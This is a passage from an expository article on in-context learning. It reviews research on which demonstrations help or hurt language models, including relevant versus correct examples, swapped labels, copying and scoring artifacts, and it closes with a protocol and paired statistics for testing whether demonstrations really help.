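These tasks were not designed to be new, and the prompt described each of them in words. GPT-4o relied almost entirely on that description. It wrote five patterns per task, and the best of them classified 68.6% of new cases correctly with or without the 30 examples in the prompt. Qwen2-VL 72B did slightly better without the examples (65.0%) than with them (63.8%).

A model that already knows what fake reviews tend to look like has little to gain from seeing more, which may partly explain this result. But GPT-4o also largely ignored examples that contradicted its expectations. When Liu and colleagues swapped all the labels, so that genuine reviews appeared as fake and fake ones as genuine, its accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 67.5% when each example had its own label. A model that followed the swapped examples would have written the opposite pattern, and its accuracy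 should have dropped to about 31%.

Ignoring the labels may have been reasonable. The model was told to find a pattern in one class, but the labels contradicted that instruction, so it had to choose between them. In the picture study, the demonstrations never conflicted with the question, and each query contained the evidence for its answer. The demonstrations also had an error to correct, since the usual answer was wrong on every edited picture, whereas GPT-4o's stock ideas about fake reviews were right more often than not.

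The two studies also test different abilities. A model may be able to answer the next case in the same way as the demonstrations without being able to state what they have in common. Labelled examples were still useful to Liu and colleagues with no demonstrations in the prompt. When they scored GPT-4o's patterns on a separate labelled set and had the model improve on the best ones, the patterns' average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.8%.

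## Which examples help and which do harm

When a model writes its own demonstrations for a hard query, the more relevant a demonstration is, the more likely the model is to get it wrong. Suppose a model is unsure of the library's date rule and has to reserve *Middlemarch* until 10 June. It can easily write a correct `find` command, but that command contains no date, so it can't help with the query. A reservation until 9 June would be much more relevant, but to write it correctly the model has to work out that 205 days are left in the year, which is as hard as answering the query.

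### Relevant demonstrations with wrong answers

Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, measured this trade-off with GPT-3.5. They used analogical prompting, in which the model writes and solves problems before the query, and changed only the kind of problem it had to write. They also checked by hand 50 of the problems GPT-3.5 wrote for MATH under each of three instructions.

| Problems the model had to write | GSM8K | MATH | Five BIG-Bench Hard tasks | Generated MATH problems solved correctly |
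|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the query | 71.5% | 33.3% | 63.2% | 62% |
| Not applicable to the query | 75.5% | 36.1% | 61.9% | 72% |
| Random, same type of task | 75.1% | 36.3% | 60.4% | 86% |
| Random, other types of task | 76.3% | 34.1% | 56.4% | not checked |
| Random biology questions | 75.3% | 34.6% | 61.7% | not checked |

Relevant problems gave the lowest score on both mathematics benchmarks. GPT-3.5 did better at school arithmetic after answering biology questions, such as explaining photosynthesis, than after solving similar word problems. Qin and colleagues didn't test it without demonstrations, but He and colleagues did, and it scored 75.0% on GSM8K. So the biology questions probably had no effect, and the relevant problems probably did harm. However, analogical prompting helped in He and colleagues' comparison, so the harm may depend on the version of GPT-3.5.

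Relevant problems worked best as examples on BIG-Bench Hard, but they beat biology questions by only 1.5 points. Biology questions beat random problems from other fields by 5.3 points, although neither set was related to the queries. Something other than relevance must explain this larger difference.

To test whether wrong answers were to blame, Qin and colleagues moved the generated problems into a separate prompt and paired them with GPT-3.5's own answers, GPT-4's mostly correct answers, or random numbers.

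| Answers in the demonstrations | MATH, relevant | MATH, random problems | GSM8K, relevant | GSM8K, random problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own | 37.0% | 39.2% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4's | 44.4% | 40.0% | 75.2% | 75.6% |
| Random numbers | 36.0% | 37.8% | 70.0% | 68.4% |

With GPT-4's answers, relevant problems led to higher scores on MATH. The scores appear to come from a single sample of 500 queries, so the difference would be 22 queries. On GSM8K, relevance made practically no difference once the answers were right, perhaps because GPT-3.5 could already solve most of those problems.

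Qin and colleagues conclude that accuracy is the key factor in mathematics, but their third version complicates this. With relevant problems as demonstrations, the MATH score fell only one point when the share of correct answers dropped from 62% to almost none, but rose 7.4 points when it increased from 62% to nearly all. One explanation is that GPT-3.5 probably wrote correct demonstrations for easy queries, where it didn't need them, and wrong ones for hard queries, where only GPT-4's corrections gave it something it could use.

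Relevant demonstrations can therefore help once their answers are right, but a model's own first attempt isn't a reliable source of right answers for hard queries. Using GPT-4 to correct them makes little practical sense, since a user with access to GPT-4 could give it the query directly. It is better to use a tool that can check a demonstration without being able to answer the query. The library's software could check one by running a generated command, and Ye and colleagues' filter checked worked solutions by turning them into programs.

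A person can also check a few demonstrations once and reuse them for every query. When Qin and colleagues did this with random mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 scored 75.7% on GSM8K and 36.8% on MATH. A fixed set of checked biology questions gave 77.9% and 34.9%. Both sets beat the relevant problems that GPT-3.5 wrote for each query, and they used much less compute. But on MATH both scored well below the 44.4% that relevant problems with corrected answers achieved. The ranking on GSM8K was the same for Llama 3 8B, which scored 69.5% with its own relevant problems and 76.8% with the checked biology set.

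### Writing a demonstration and reading one

In analogical prompting, the model writes the demonstrations in the same response as its answer. Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not the Example, but the Process* that most of the benefit comes from writing them this way. They compared answering directly, writing a related problem with its answer just before answering, and reading a generated problem in a separate prompt.

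All five models tested did best on both GSM8K and MATH when they wrote a problem before answering. GPT-4.1 scored 48.8% on GSM8K when it answered directly, 57.9% when it wrote a problem first and 49.1% when it read one. Reading gave more of this benefit on MATH, where GPT-4.1 scored 33.3% when it answered directly, 39.4% after writing a problem and 37.4% after reading one.

These scores are low for GPT-4.1 because the main tests left out chain of thought. Without chain of thought, anything the model writes before its answer gives it extra computation. With chain of thought on MATH, writing a problem first raised accuracy by only 1.2 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.8 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

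The paper's control experiments also suggest that much of the benefit doesn't come from inventing a problem. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote 50 random letters before answering, its GSM8K score rose from 32.7% to 33.8%, nearly half the improvement from writing a real problem (35.2%). In another control, the models read a generated problem and copied it out before answering. On MATH, copying closed about two thirds of the score gap between reading a problem and writing one for GPT-4o, and 70% of it for Gemini.

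The content of the demonstration still matters. Gwak and colleagues took the problems that GPT-4o had written just before answering and put them in a separate prompt. The problems alone preserved about half of the gain over answering directly on GSM8K, but almost none on MATH. Adding a sentence on why the model had created each problem had a much larger effect, raising Llama 3.3 70B from 33.6% to 41.6% on GSM8K even when the model only read the problem. The explanation may have helped the model identify what to use from the demonstration. Or the model may have imitated the explanation and explained its own answer before giving it, which would be a form of chain of thought.

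### A model's own worked solutions

Demonstrations can also be solutions the model itself wrote earlier for other problems. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* compared these with the dataset's solutions. With 16 geometry demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.6% using the dataset's solutions and 35.6% using its own, even though its own were all selected to have wrong final answers. Qwen3 14B gained less. On number theory, replacing the dataset's solutions with the model's own first attempts, right or wrong, raised its score from 86.3% to 89.3% with 16 demonstrations and from 91.2% to 94.4% with 128.

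The paper's explanation is that a model can more easily follow reasoning in its own style. If so, solutions from a stronger model should also be harder to use, but the results are mixed. Qwen3 8B did better on number theory with 16 solutions from the 14B model (86.3%) than with 16 of its own (83.6%). With 128 solutions, its own were clearly better (88.5% against 81.2%).

To test how closely the models followed the reasoning in their demonstrations, the researchers kept every geometry question and final answer but replaced every worked solution with the one from the first demonstration. With 16 demonstrations, this made no difference to Qwen3 8B's accuracy. With 128, it lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 65.8% for Qwen3 8B and from 73.1% to 70.6% for Qwen3 14B. The researchers take these drops as evidence that models learn procedures from demonstrations. But going from 16 to 128 demonstrations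 raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 9.4 points with the right solutions and by 8.1 points with the mismatched ones. So most of Qwen3 8B's gain from the longer prompt, and about half of Qwen3 14B's, didn't depend on reasoning that matched the questions.

Showing a model its own solutions doesn't always help. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, gave each of three small models three of its own successful solutions and tested them on MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. Compared with a plain instruction to reason step by step, the solutions raised Gemma 4 E4B's accuracy from 67.7% to 77.9%, but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 83.2% to 79.8% and Ministral 3 8B's from 87.5% to 68.1%. Gemma often failed to put its final answer in the required box, so part of its gain may come from learning the format. Ministral had little room to improve, and the length of the prompt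 may have hurt its accuracy, since Zhang and colleagues found that long contexts can cancel out the benefit of useful demonstrations.

These findings are compatible with Gwak and colleagues' because the baselines differ. Gwak and colleagues found that reading a generated problem is often hardly better than having no demonstration. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* found that a model's own solutions are often better than the dataset's, which is a weaker baseline. It also reports that adding dataset solutions often made models without extended reasoning worse. Llama could therefore do better with its own solutions than with the dataset's and still do just as well with no demonstrations.

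The success of wrong solutions is harder to reconcile with Qin and colleagues' emphasis on accuracy. A solution with a wrong final answer may still consist mostly of valid steps, and their own test with random numbers suggests that wrong final answers alone do little damage. In their study, GPT-3.5 also wrote its relevant problems for a particular query, so a misunderstanding of that query could affect both the demonstration and the answer. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, the model had solved a fixed set of other problems, so a mistake in one of them was less likely to be the mistake it would make on the query.

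### Demonstrations that look too much like the query

Even a correct demonstration can mislead a model if it resembles the query but requires a different method. One geometry query in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* involves a right triangle with short sides of 60 and 80. A line drops from the right angle to the longest side, and the model must find the longer of the two pieces, which is 64. A search for similar questions returned a problem about right triangles with 60-degree angles, which is solved by halving a length twice. Both questions describe a diagram of right triangles and ask for a length, but the demonstration's method doesn't solve the query.

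The researchers chose demonstrations by how similar their questions were to the query, and averaged the results over five models. When the task was to sort banking requests into categories, the most similar demonstrations worked better than the least similar ones, because similar requests usually have the same label. On geometry, number theory and detective stories, the most similar demonstrations did worse than both the least similar ones and an unsorted set.

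Demonstrations that closely match the query can sharply lower the accuracy of models trained to reason at length. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) searched 114,000 worked problems for those closest to each query and gave them to Qwen3 and other reasoning models, with detailed solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three demonstrations lowered it by 4 to 8 points. Accuracy fell even for the two models that had trained on solutions in the same style.

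Wang and colleagues attribute the harm partly to copying and partly to a failure to adapt the method. In one case, the query allowed people to sit next to each other as long as nobody had a neighbour on both sides. The demonstration forbade certain adjacent pairs, and the model wrongly concluded that no two people could sit together. Their example of copying is less convincing because the copied step was correct for the query. A demonstration had split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each added up to about 18, and the model did the same for a query about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the sums of alternate digits to differ by a multiple of 11, which here is possible only if both sums are 18.

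One remedy is to have the model compare the demonstration with the query, write down which techniques carry over, and then solve the query with the demonstration removed. This raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on AIME from 50.0% to 54.0%, while a majority vote over three attempts without demonstrations reached 51.3%. With extra rounds of self-correction, the method reached 60.0%, but voting over 32 attempts reached 62.0%. Using demonstrations this way turned a loss into a gain, but repeated attempts produced about the same gain.

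The order of the demonstrations can matter too. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* treats each demonstration as a point in a learned representation and orders them so that the path through the points has few sharp turns. This raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 76.0% to 81.2% with 16 geometry demonstrations, but by only 0.2 points with 128. On number theory with 16 demonstrations, accuracy fell slightly. In a stricter test on geometry, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% when 16 demonstrations were ordered to have few sharp turns and 72.7% when the same 16 were ordered to have many. An order with few sharp turns resembles the gradual paths used in domain adaptation, except that it doesn't have to lead to the query.

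### Measuring whether a correct demonstration is useful

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, separate the correctness of a demonstration from its utility. A demonstration is correct if its output is the right one for its input. The utility of demonstration i in a set D is the change in error when someone removes it:

utility of i = R(D without i) − R(D)

R is the error rate on a chosen kind of query. If the error rate is 12% without the demonstration and 10% with it, the demonstration's utility is +2 points. A negative utility means the model would do better without the demonstration.

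A demonstration's utility depends on the rest of the prompt as well as on the queries. Suppose the library's prompt contains two copies of the demonstration that pairs 1 March with 305. If one copy is removed, the other still rules out the month-and-day reading, so each has a utility of about zero. Removing both could make the answer wrong, so a user who drops every zero-utility demonstration at once could lose essential information.

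Qiu and colleagues ran their main experiment on SST-2, in which a model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They edited the sentences in the demonstrations and updated the labels to match. For example, a sentence that calls a film wonderful is positive if it begins "I can say" and negative if it begins "I can't say". The edited demonstrations are correct, and each comes with the instruction to judge sentiment.

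Llama 2 7B scored 96.4% with no demonstrations. A set of 32 ordinary demonstrations raised accuracy to 100.0%, a utility of +3.6 points, while a set of 32 edited ones lowered it to 56.9%, close to guessing and a utility of −39.5 points. Accuracy fell slowly at first as more demonstrations were edited. It was still 95.0% with half of them edited and 80.3% with three quarters edited.

Irrelevant sentences did much less harm. When all 32 demonstrations contained neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east", Llama 2 7B scored 85.6%, and the 14 other models scored about 95% or more. So the edited demonstrations did more than distract the model. They pair words of praise with the label "negative", and a model that learns this association instead of the role of "can't" will misjudge ordinary praise.

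Edited demonstrations barely hurt the largest recent models. With only edited demonstrations, Gemma 4 31B scored 99.9% and Qwen3.5 27B scored 99.4%. Size seems to matter at least as much as age, since the older Llama 3.1 70B scored 100.0%, while the newer Gemma 4 2B fell to 83.2%. However, judging a sentence's sentiment is very easy for a large model, so demonstrations can do little harm or good on this task.

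The pattern was similar on harder tasks. Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to the logic problems in the demonstrations and shuffled the premises, without changing the solutions. On the hardest problems, this lowered Qwen2.5 14B's score from 74.5% to 67.6%, still well above the 56.5% it scored without demonstrations. Gemma 4 31B did best without demonstrations (87.3%), and scored 85.9% with ordinary ones and 84.6% with edited ones. In arithmetic, adding irrelevant numbers to the demonstrations lowered Llama 2 7B's score on the more complex problems from 50.5% to 28.2%, but didn't hurt the larger Llama 2 models.

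The position of the edited demonstrations had no consistent effect. With 28 of 32 demonstrations edited, Llama 2 7B did worst when the edited ones came last, next to the query, while Llama 3.1 8B did worst when they came first. So the end of the prompt is not always the best place for a demonstration similar to the query.

### When the query is unusual as well

So far, the queries were ordinary and the demonstrations unusual. The reverse case bears more directly on unfamiliar queries, and Qiu and colleagues report it in their appendix. They edited the test sentences in the same way and tested 15 models with different mixtures of demonstrations. Seven of them show the range of results:

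| Model, tested on edited queries | No demonstrations | 32 ordinary | 24 ordinary, 8 edited | 32 edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.1% | 37.3% | 85.2% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89.1% | 80.2% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 58.2% | 39.2% | 24.6% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.5% | 46.1% | 66.2% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
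| Gemma 4 31B | 97.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Eleven of the 15 models did worse on the edited queries with ordinary demonstrations than with none. Ordinary demonstrations, even correct ones, can therefore make a model fail on unusual queries it could otherwise handle. Qwen2.5 32B classified about four fifths of the edited queries correctly with no demonstrations, but did worse than guessing with 32 ordinary ones.

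Nine of the 15 models did better with demonstrations that resembled the edited queries than with no demonstrations. For Qwen2.5 32B, these demonstrations brought roughly one more query in five within its competence. Llama 2 7B scored 40.7 points higher with them than with ordinary demonstrations, but it did best with no demonstrations. Someone who compared only the two sets could easily miss that both made the model perform worse.

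The smallest models, by contrast, became less accurate as the share of edited demonstrations rose. With 32 edited demonstrations, Qwen3.5 2B gave the wrong label 84% of the time, far more often than if it had guessed, so it was evidently using something in the prompt, but incorrectly. Gemma 4 2B's accuracy fell to 28.8%.

These edited sentences are unlikely to be out-of-distribution for any of the models, since negation is common in ordinary text. They are only out-of-demonstration, when the prompt contains ordinary reviews. The experiment provides little evidence about interpolation, because the edited demonstrations were of the same kind as the edited queries and didn't lie between them and the ordinary demonstrations. But it does show that a capable model may need only a few matching demonstrations. With eight edited demonstrations among 24 ordinary ones, Qwen2.5 72B scored 99.0% on edited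 queries and 99.9% on ordinary ones. With the same mixture, Llama 2 7B scored 98.5% on ordinary queries but only 51.9% on edited ones.

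## Testing whether the examples really help

Whether demonstrations seem to help depends on what they are compared with. On the edited film reviews, Llama 2 7B did much better with matching demonstrations than with ordinary ones, but it did best with no demonstrations. Even when a model does better with demonstrations than without them, the gain may be a surface effect of label names, answer format, copying or extra computation.

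### Labels and layout

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* covered 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. With 16 demonstrations per prompt, replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by at most 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

Other changes lowered scores more. Using random English words as labels, so that a film review might be labelled "lamp", lowered scores by 5 to 16 points in models that predicted the label directly. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Listing inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, was no better overall than giving no demonstrations. The demonstrations seem to have helped mainly by showing which labels were allowed, what kind of text to expect and that a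 label follows each text.

Those models only had to pick the most probable label from a list. A chatbot writes its answer freely, and the scoring software may not be able to use it. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, measured how much of the gain from demonstrations comes from fixing such answers. They gave five random demonstrations to Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and two versions of GPT-3.5 on nine classification datasets.

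Suppose a model must classify 100 reviews as "positive" or "negative". Without demonstrations, it gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and answers "neutral" for the other 20. With demonstrations, it always uses an allowed label. Twelve of the 20 neutral answers become right, eight wrong answers become right and six right answers become wrong, so accuracy rises by 14 points. Long and colleagues would attribute 12 of those points to the label space (the set of allowed labels) and two to discrimination (the ability to tell positive reviews from negative ones).

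In these tests, demonstrations always produced gains from label space and format, but their effect on discrimination was erratic, and on every dataset at least one model became worse at it. A detailed instruction that listed the allowed labels worked about as well as demonstrations, except with Llama 2. Adding demonstrations to that instruction helped the GPT-3.5 models very little.

This way of dividing the gain probably overstates the effect of label space. When a model answers "neutral", it may also be unable to identify the right label, and the demonstrations may help it do so, but the method attributes every such correction to label space. The instruction test doesn't have this problem, so it's stronger evidence that much of the gain came from showing the model how to answer.

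### When correct labels matter

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) replied that the small average effect of random labels hid large differences between tasks. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by 0.309 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. At that rate, random labels in a two-label task, which are right half the time, would lower accuracy by about 15 points. On a hate-speech dataset, the accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. On most of the datasets where labels hardly mattered, the models classified poorly even with correct labels.

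The paper also proposes a ratio for the share of the gain that depends on correct labels:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − zero-shot accuracy)

If a model scores 60% with no demonstrations, 75% with randomly labeled ones and 80% with correctly labeled ones, 5 of the 20 points gained, or a quarter, depend on correct labels.

A model that does well with random labels may still be able to learn from labels. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so a capable model may fall back on its prior knowledge. Consistently swapped labels are a better test because they contain a rule that contradicts the words' usual meanings. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test with 16 demonstrations per label in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. When they swapped every label in the demonstrations but scored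 the answers against the original labels, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a version of InstructGPT, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it followed the swapped rule on most queries. Small models barely changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to about chance.

They also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". On a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did little better than guessing, while the 540-billion-parameter model did much better. So correct labels matter more for larger models, which can learn from them.

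Training can weaken this effect. The instruction-tuned versions of PaLM were better than the originals at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but worse at following swapped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) restored the ability to follow swapped labels by training models on demonstrations with arbitrary symbols as labels, although the training included no swapped labels. A model that still labels a good review "positive" when the demonstrations swap the labels may therefore still be able to learn from demonstrations.

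Results for small models are mixed. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with as few as 1.2 billion parameters learned swapped labels on some tasks, while *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that in-context learning without fine-tuning struggled badly with swapped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models never learn the swap. Part of its evidence is that no answer matched both the true label and the swapped one, but with two labels no answer could match both, because they always differ. Its more informative evidence is that about 52% of answers on two sentiment datasets matched the swapped label, which is close to the rate expected from guessing.

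Correct outputs in the demonstrations also matter when a task has no short list of labels. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), shuffling the outputs among recordings made two audio-language models' speech transcripts worse, though the models still learned the output format.

### Copying an answer from the prompt

If a prompt about musicians and their instruments contains three guitarists, a model can get the next guitarist right by repeating "guitar". Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested how much this kind of copying matters in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). They trained a model with 1 billion parameters and gave it 34 tasks with five demonstrations per prompt. They then repeated the test with only demonstrations whose answers differed from the right answer to the query.

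Average accuracy fell from 20.6% to 15.1%. It dropped from 32.7% to 0.3% on news topics and from 23.9% to zero on musicians' instruments. It stayed at 4.3% on translating single words into English, presumably because the right word was rarely in the prompt to begin with.

To discourage copying, Şahin and colleagues also trained a version of the model while ignoring errors on the 31.7% of tokens that it could have predicted by repeating an earlier sequence. This version scored 19.5% in the ordinary test and 22.1% when the right answer was missing from the demonstrations. Models can therefore learn to use demonstrations for tasks that need a new answer even when they are much worse at copying.

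Removing the demonstrations that have the query's correct label can also make a test unfair. On sentiment, this reduced the ordinary model's accuracy from 64.6% to 2.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. If the correct label is "positive", all the remaining demonstrations are labelled "negative", and the model repeats that label. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found the same behaviour in six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", the models recognised at most 12% of dog descriptions, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3 8B still got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were.

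Removing the right answer from the examples is a sensible control when many answers are possible, as in translation. When there are only two or three labels, it's better to include each label equally often.

### Better reasoning or easier marking

Demonstrations can raise a score on mathematics problems just by making the answers easier for software to read. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) told models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, but common evaluation software for GSM8K, the set of school word problems, ignored the box and took the last number in the response. If a model boxed the right answer, 18, and then added that the job would take 2 days, the software would record 2. The demonstrations ended with "So the answer is" and a number, which encouraged models to finish in a way the software could read.

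Cheng and colleagues first corrected the marking of only the zero-shot answers, which made the comparison uneven, and zero-shot prompting did best on GSM8K. After they corrected the marking of the few-shot answers too, eight demonstrations still did no better than none for most of the stronger models, such as the larger Qwen2.5 models. This held for GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark, and for several ways of choosing the demonstrations.

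Demonstrations with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max worked better than the standard ones but rarely beat zero-shot prompting. Even replacing half of the words in the demonstrations with "XXX" had little effect on Qwen2.5 72B's performance. Weaker models such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B still gained from demonstrations after the correction, so the demonstrations helped them with more than layout.

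Both kinds of prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which makes this a fairer comparison than comparing a worked solution with a bare question. But the stronger models could already solve most of these problems, so the result doesn't show that they could do without demonstrations when only the demonstrations contain the rule, as with the library's dates.

An equal score also doesn't mean that demonstrations had no effect. With eight demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B solved 92 GSM8K problems that it got wrong without them, but got 91 wrong that it had solved without them. It got another 91 wrong in both cases. The demonstrations therefore changed the result on 183 problems but barely changed the score. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the content of the demonstrations, since any change to a prompt can change a borderline answer.

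### Eliciting an ability or adding one

An evaluator can test whether demonstrations elicit an ability or add one by checking whether the model's correct answers depend on information in the demonstrations. Demonstrations elicit an ability if the model can also succeed with a prompt that leaves out the task's rule, such as one that only specifies the answer format. They add an ability, in this limited sense, if the model needs them to find the rule and its answers change when the demonstrations follow a different rule.

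Suppose the evaluator changes the library's demonstrations to count days from the start of the year, so the number for 1 March becomes 60 instead of 305. If the model now answers 161 for 10 June instead of 204, it is getting the rule from the prompt. But the model could already count days, so the demonstrations added a convention and not a new arithmetic skill.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* argues that the results with random labels suggest demonstrations mostly help a model recover abilities from pretraining. It warns that in-context learning may fail when the model hasn't already captured how inputs relate to labels. The results with "foo" and "bar" show that large models can do more than recover abilities, but perhaps not much more, because a model that already recognises positive reviews only has to learn a new name for them.

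Pan and colleagues use the term "task recognition" for a model's ability to work out the task from the inputs and labels without seeing how they are paired. Using arbitrary symbols as labels makes this harder, but symbols can have associations too. The models Pan and colleagues tested, for example, tended to treat "0" as negative. An evaluator can cancel out such a bias by using "0" for negative reviews in half of the tests and for positive reviews in the other half.

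Success is stronger evidence that the examples help when the evaluator draws the rule at random after the model's training, because the weights can't contain that particular rule. The random codes and Gemini's randomly generated sorting rule came closest to this. Even then, the model may be learning the rule from the examples with an ability it acquired in training, as the small transformers did with new linear functions.

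Demonstrations can also suppress an ability. Without demonstrations, most of the models Liu tested could tell descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats with 90% to 100% accuracy. When every demonstration was labeled "cat", "dog" still scored higher than "cat" in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B for nearly every description of a dog, and only later layers reversed this. The test used only descriptions of dogs, so it can't distinguish a model that computed the right answer and then discarded it from one whose middle layers favor "dog" in general.

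### A test protocol

An evaluator who wants to know whether intermediate demonstrations bring a query within a model's competence can test the rival explanations in this order:

1. Show that the query fails without demonstrations. One failed attempt isn't enough. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on each of 100 queries. About 50 fail on the first attempt, and if the evaluator retries only those with useless demonstrations, about 25 succeed. The demonstrations appear to have rescued half of the failures. Repeated attempts both with and without demonstrations rule out this kind of luck. If a query fails 30 times out of 30, its true success rate is probably below 10%.

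2. Match format and computation. The prompt without demonstrations should state the allowed labels and the answer format, and the scoring should accept any clear answer. The model should have the same room to reason in both cases. If it writes its own demonstrations, a control prompt should have it write a similar amount of something else. These controls rule out gains from layout, marking and extra computation.

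3. Compare different kinds of demonstrations, keeping their number and length equal. For the library query about 10 June, an intermediate demonstration might be a reservation until 1 June with the correct number, 213. The alternatives are a random library command, an irrelevant question and the same reservation with a wrong number. If the random command helps just as much, being close to the query isn't what matters. If the irrelevant question does too, the gain doesn't come from the task at all. If wrong numbers work as well as right ones, the model isn't learning the date rule from them. Wrong answers should come in two versions, one with random errors and one that consistently follows a different rule, because a model may ignore the first and learn from the second. A prompt with no demonstrations has to stay in the comparison, since even correct demonstrations can do harm.

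4. Exclude copied answers. No demonstration should contain the right answer if many answers are possible, and each label should appear equally often if there are only a few. It also helps to score a simple program that repeats the answer of the most similar demonstration. When Long and colleagues used the most similar examples as demonstrations, the models' answers often matched those examples' labels. A model that does no better than the program may only be copying.

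5. Check for contamination. If the training data isn't public, the best option is a rule or a set of facts that the evaluator generated after the model's training. This rules out recall of a memorised answer, though not practice on similar tasks.

6. Vary the distance between the seeds and the query. The evaluator should choose the measure of distance before seeing any results. If intermediate demonstrations really bridge a gap, they should help little when the query is close to the seeds and more as it moves away, until the query becomes too hard for the model. A gain that is the same at every distance points to a general benefit, such as a clearer format.

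7. Test on fresh queries. The evaluator should choose the wording, the number of demonstrations and the other settings on one set of queries and report results on another. This rules out a method that only fits the queries used to develop it.

### Is the Self-Demos gain real?

Self-Demos, the method in which a model writes demonstrations suited to each query, is a good case for this protocol. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the tool queries from 71.9% to 75.1%, or from 760 to 794 correct answers out of 1,057. If these scores came from two separate groups of 1,057 queries, the standard error of the difference would be:

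√(0.719 × 0.281/1,057 + 0.751 × 0.249/1,057) ≈ 0.0192

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 3.2 ± 3.8 percentage points, or about −0.6 to +7.0. The interval includes zero, so by this calculation the gain could be due to chance.

But He and colleagues tested both methods on the same queries. Many of these were probably easy enough to succeed with both methods or hard enough to fail with both, and such queries don't reveal which method is better. The unpaired calculation still counts the variation between easy and hard queries as noise. A paired test uses only the queries on which the result changed. If b is the number that Self-Demos fixed and c the number that it broke, the gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is:

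√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The scores show that b − c is 34, but not how large b and c are. The interval depends heavily on this:

| Fixed by Self-Demos | Broken by Self-Demos | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 20 | +1.6 to +4.8 |
| 90 | 56 | +1.0 to +5.4 |
| 134 | 100 | +0.4 to +6.0 |
| 184 | 150 | −0.2 to +6.6 |

In Cheng and colleagues' comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, the result changed on about 14% of problems. If the same share changed here, that would be about 146 queries, as in the second row, and the gain would be clearly above zero. If success with one method were independent of success with the other, about 412 queries would change, and the paired interval would be as wide as the unpaired one. Such independence is unlikely when the same model answers the same queries.

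The usual paired test for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test, which Şahin and colleagues used to compare their models. It divides b − c by √(b + c) and treats a result above 1.96 as statistically significant at the 5% level. Self-Demos' net gain of 34 would be significant if no more than about 300 queries changed, which anyone with the individual answers could quickly check.

Pairing also reduces the number of queries a test needs. If 14% of results change, an evaluator needs about 1,060 queries for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3.2 points. With separate groups, the evaluator would need about 3,000 queries in each group for the same chance.

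Even a significant paired result would warrant some caution. The 1,057 queries cover only about 300 tools, and a model that misunderstands one tool may fail on several queries at once. Intervals that treat every query as independent are then too narrow. The evaluator can correct for this by resampling whole tools instead of single queries. He and colleagues also sampled demonstrations with some randomness, so another run could give a slightly different score.

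Statistical significance wouldn't explain where the gain came from either. The main text of the paper covers some of the necessary controls:

| Control | What He and colleagues did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Failure without demonstrations | Measured zero-shot accuracy (64.5%) | Repeated attempts at each query |
| Format and computation | Tried a zero-shot instruction to think step by step (66.1%) and majority votes at similar cost | Equally long reasoning with only the seeds |
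| Kinds of demonstration | Compared seeds, other generation methods and, for mathematics, retrieved examples | Random, irrelevant and deliberately wrong demonstrations |
| Copied answers | Chose seeds that don't use the required function | A prompt that names the function without demonstrating it |
| Contamination | Chose tool use as less likely to be in the training data | A check for overlap, or newly generated tools |
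| Distance | Compared difficulty levels in MATH | Queries at different distances from the seeds |
| Fresh queries | Tested three datasets | A separate set for choosing the number of demonstrations |

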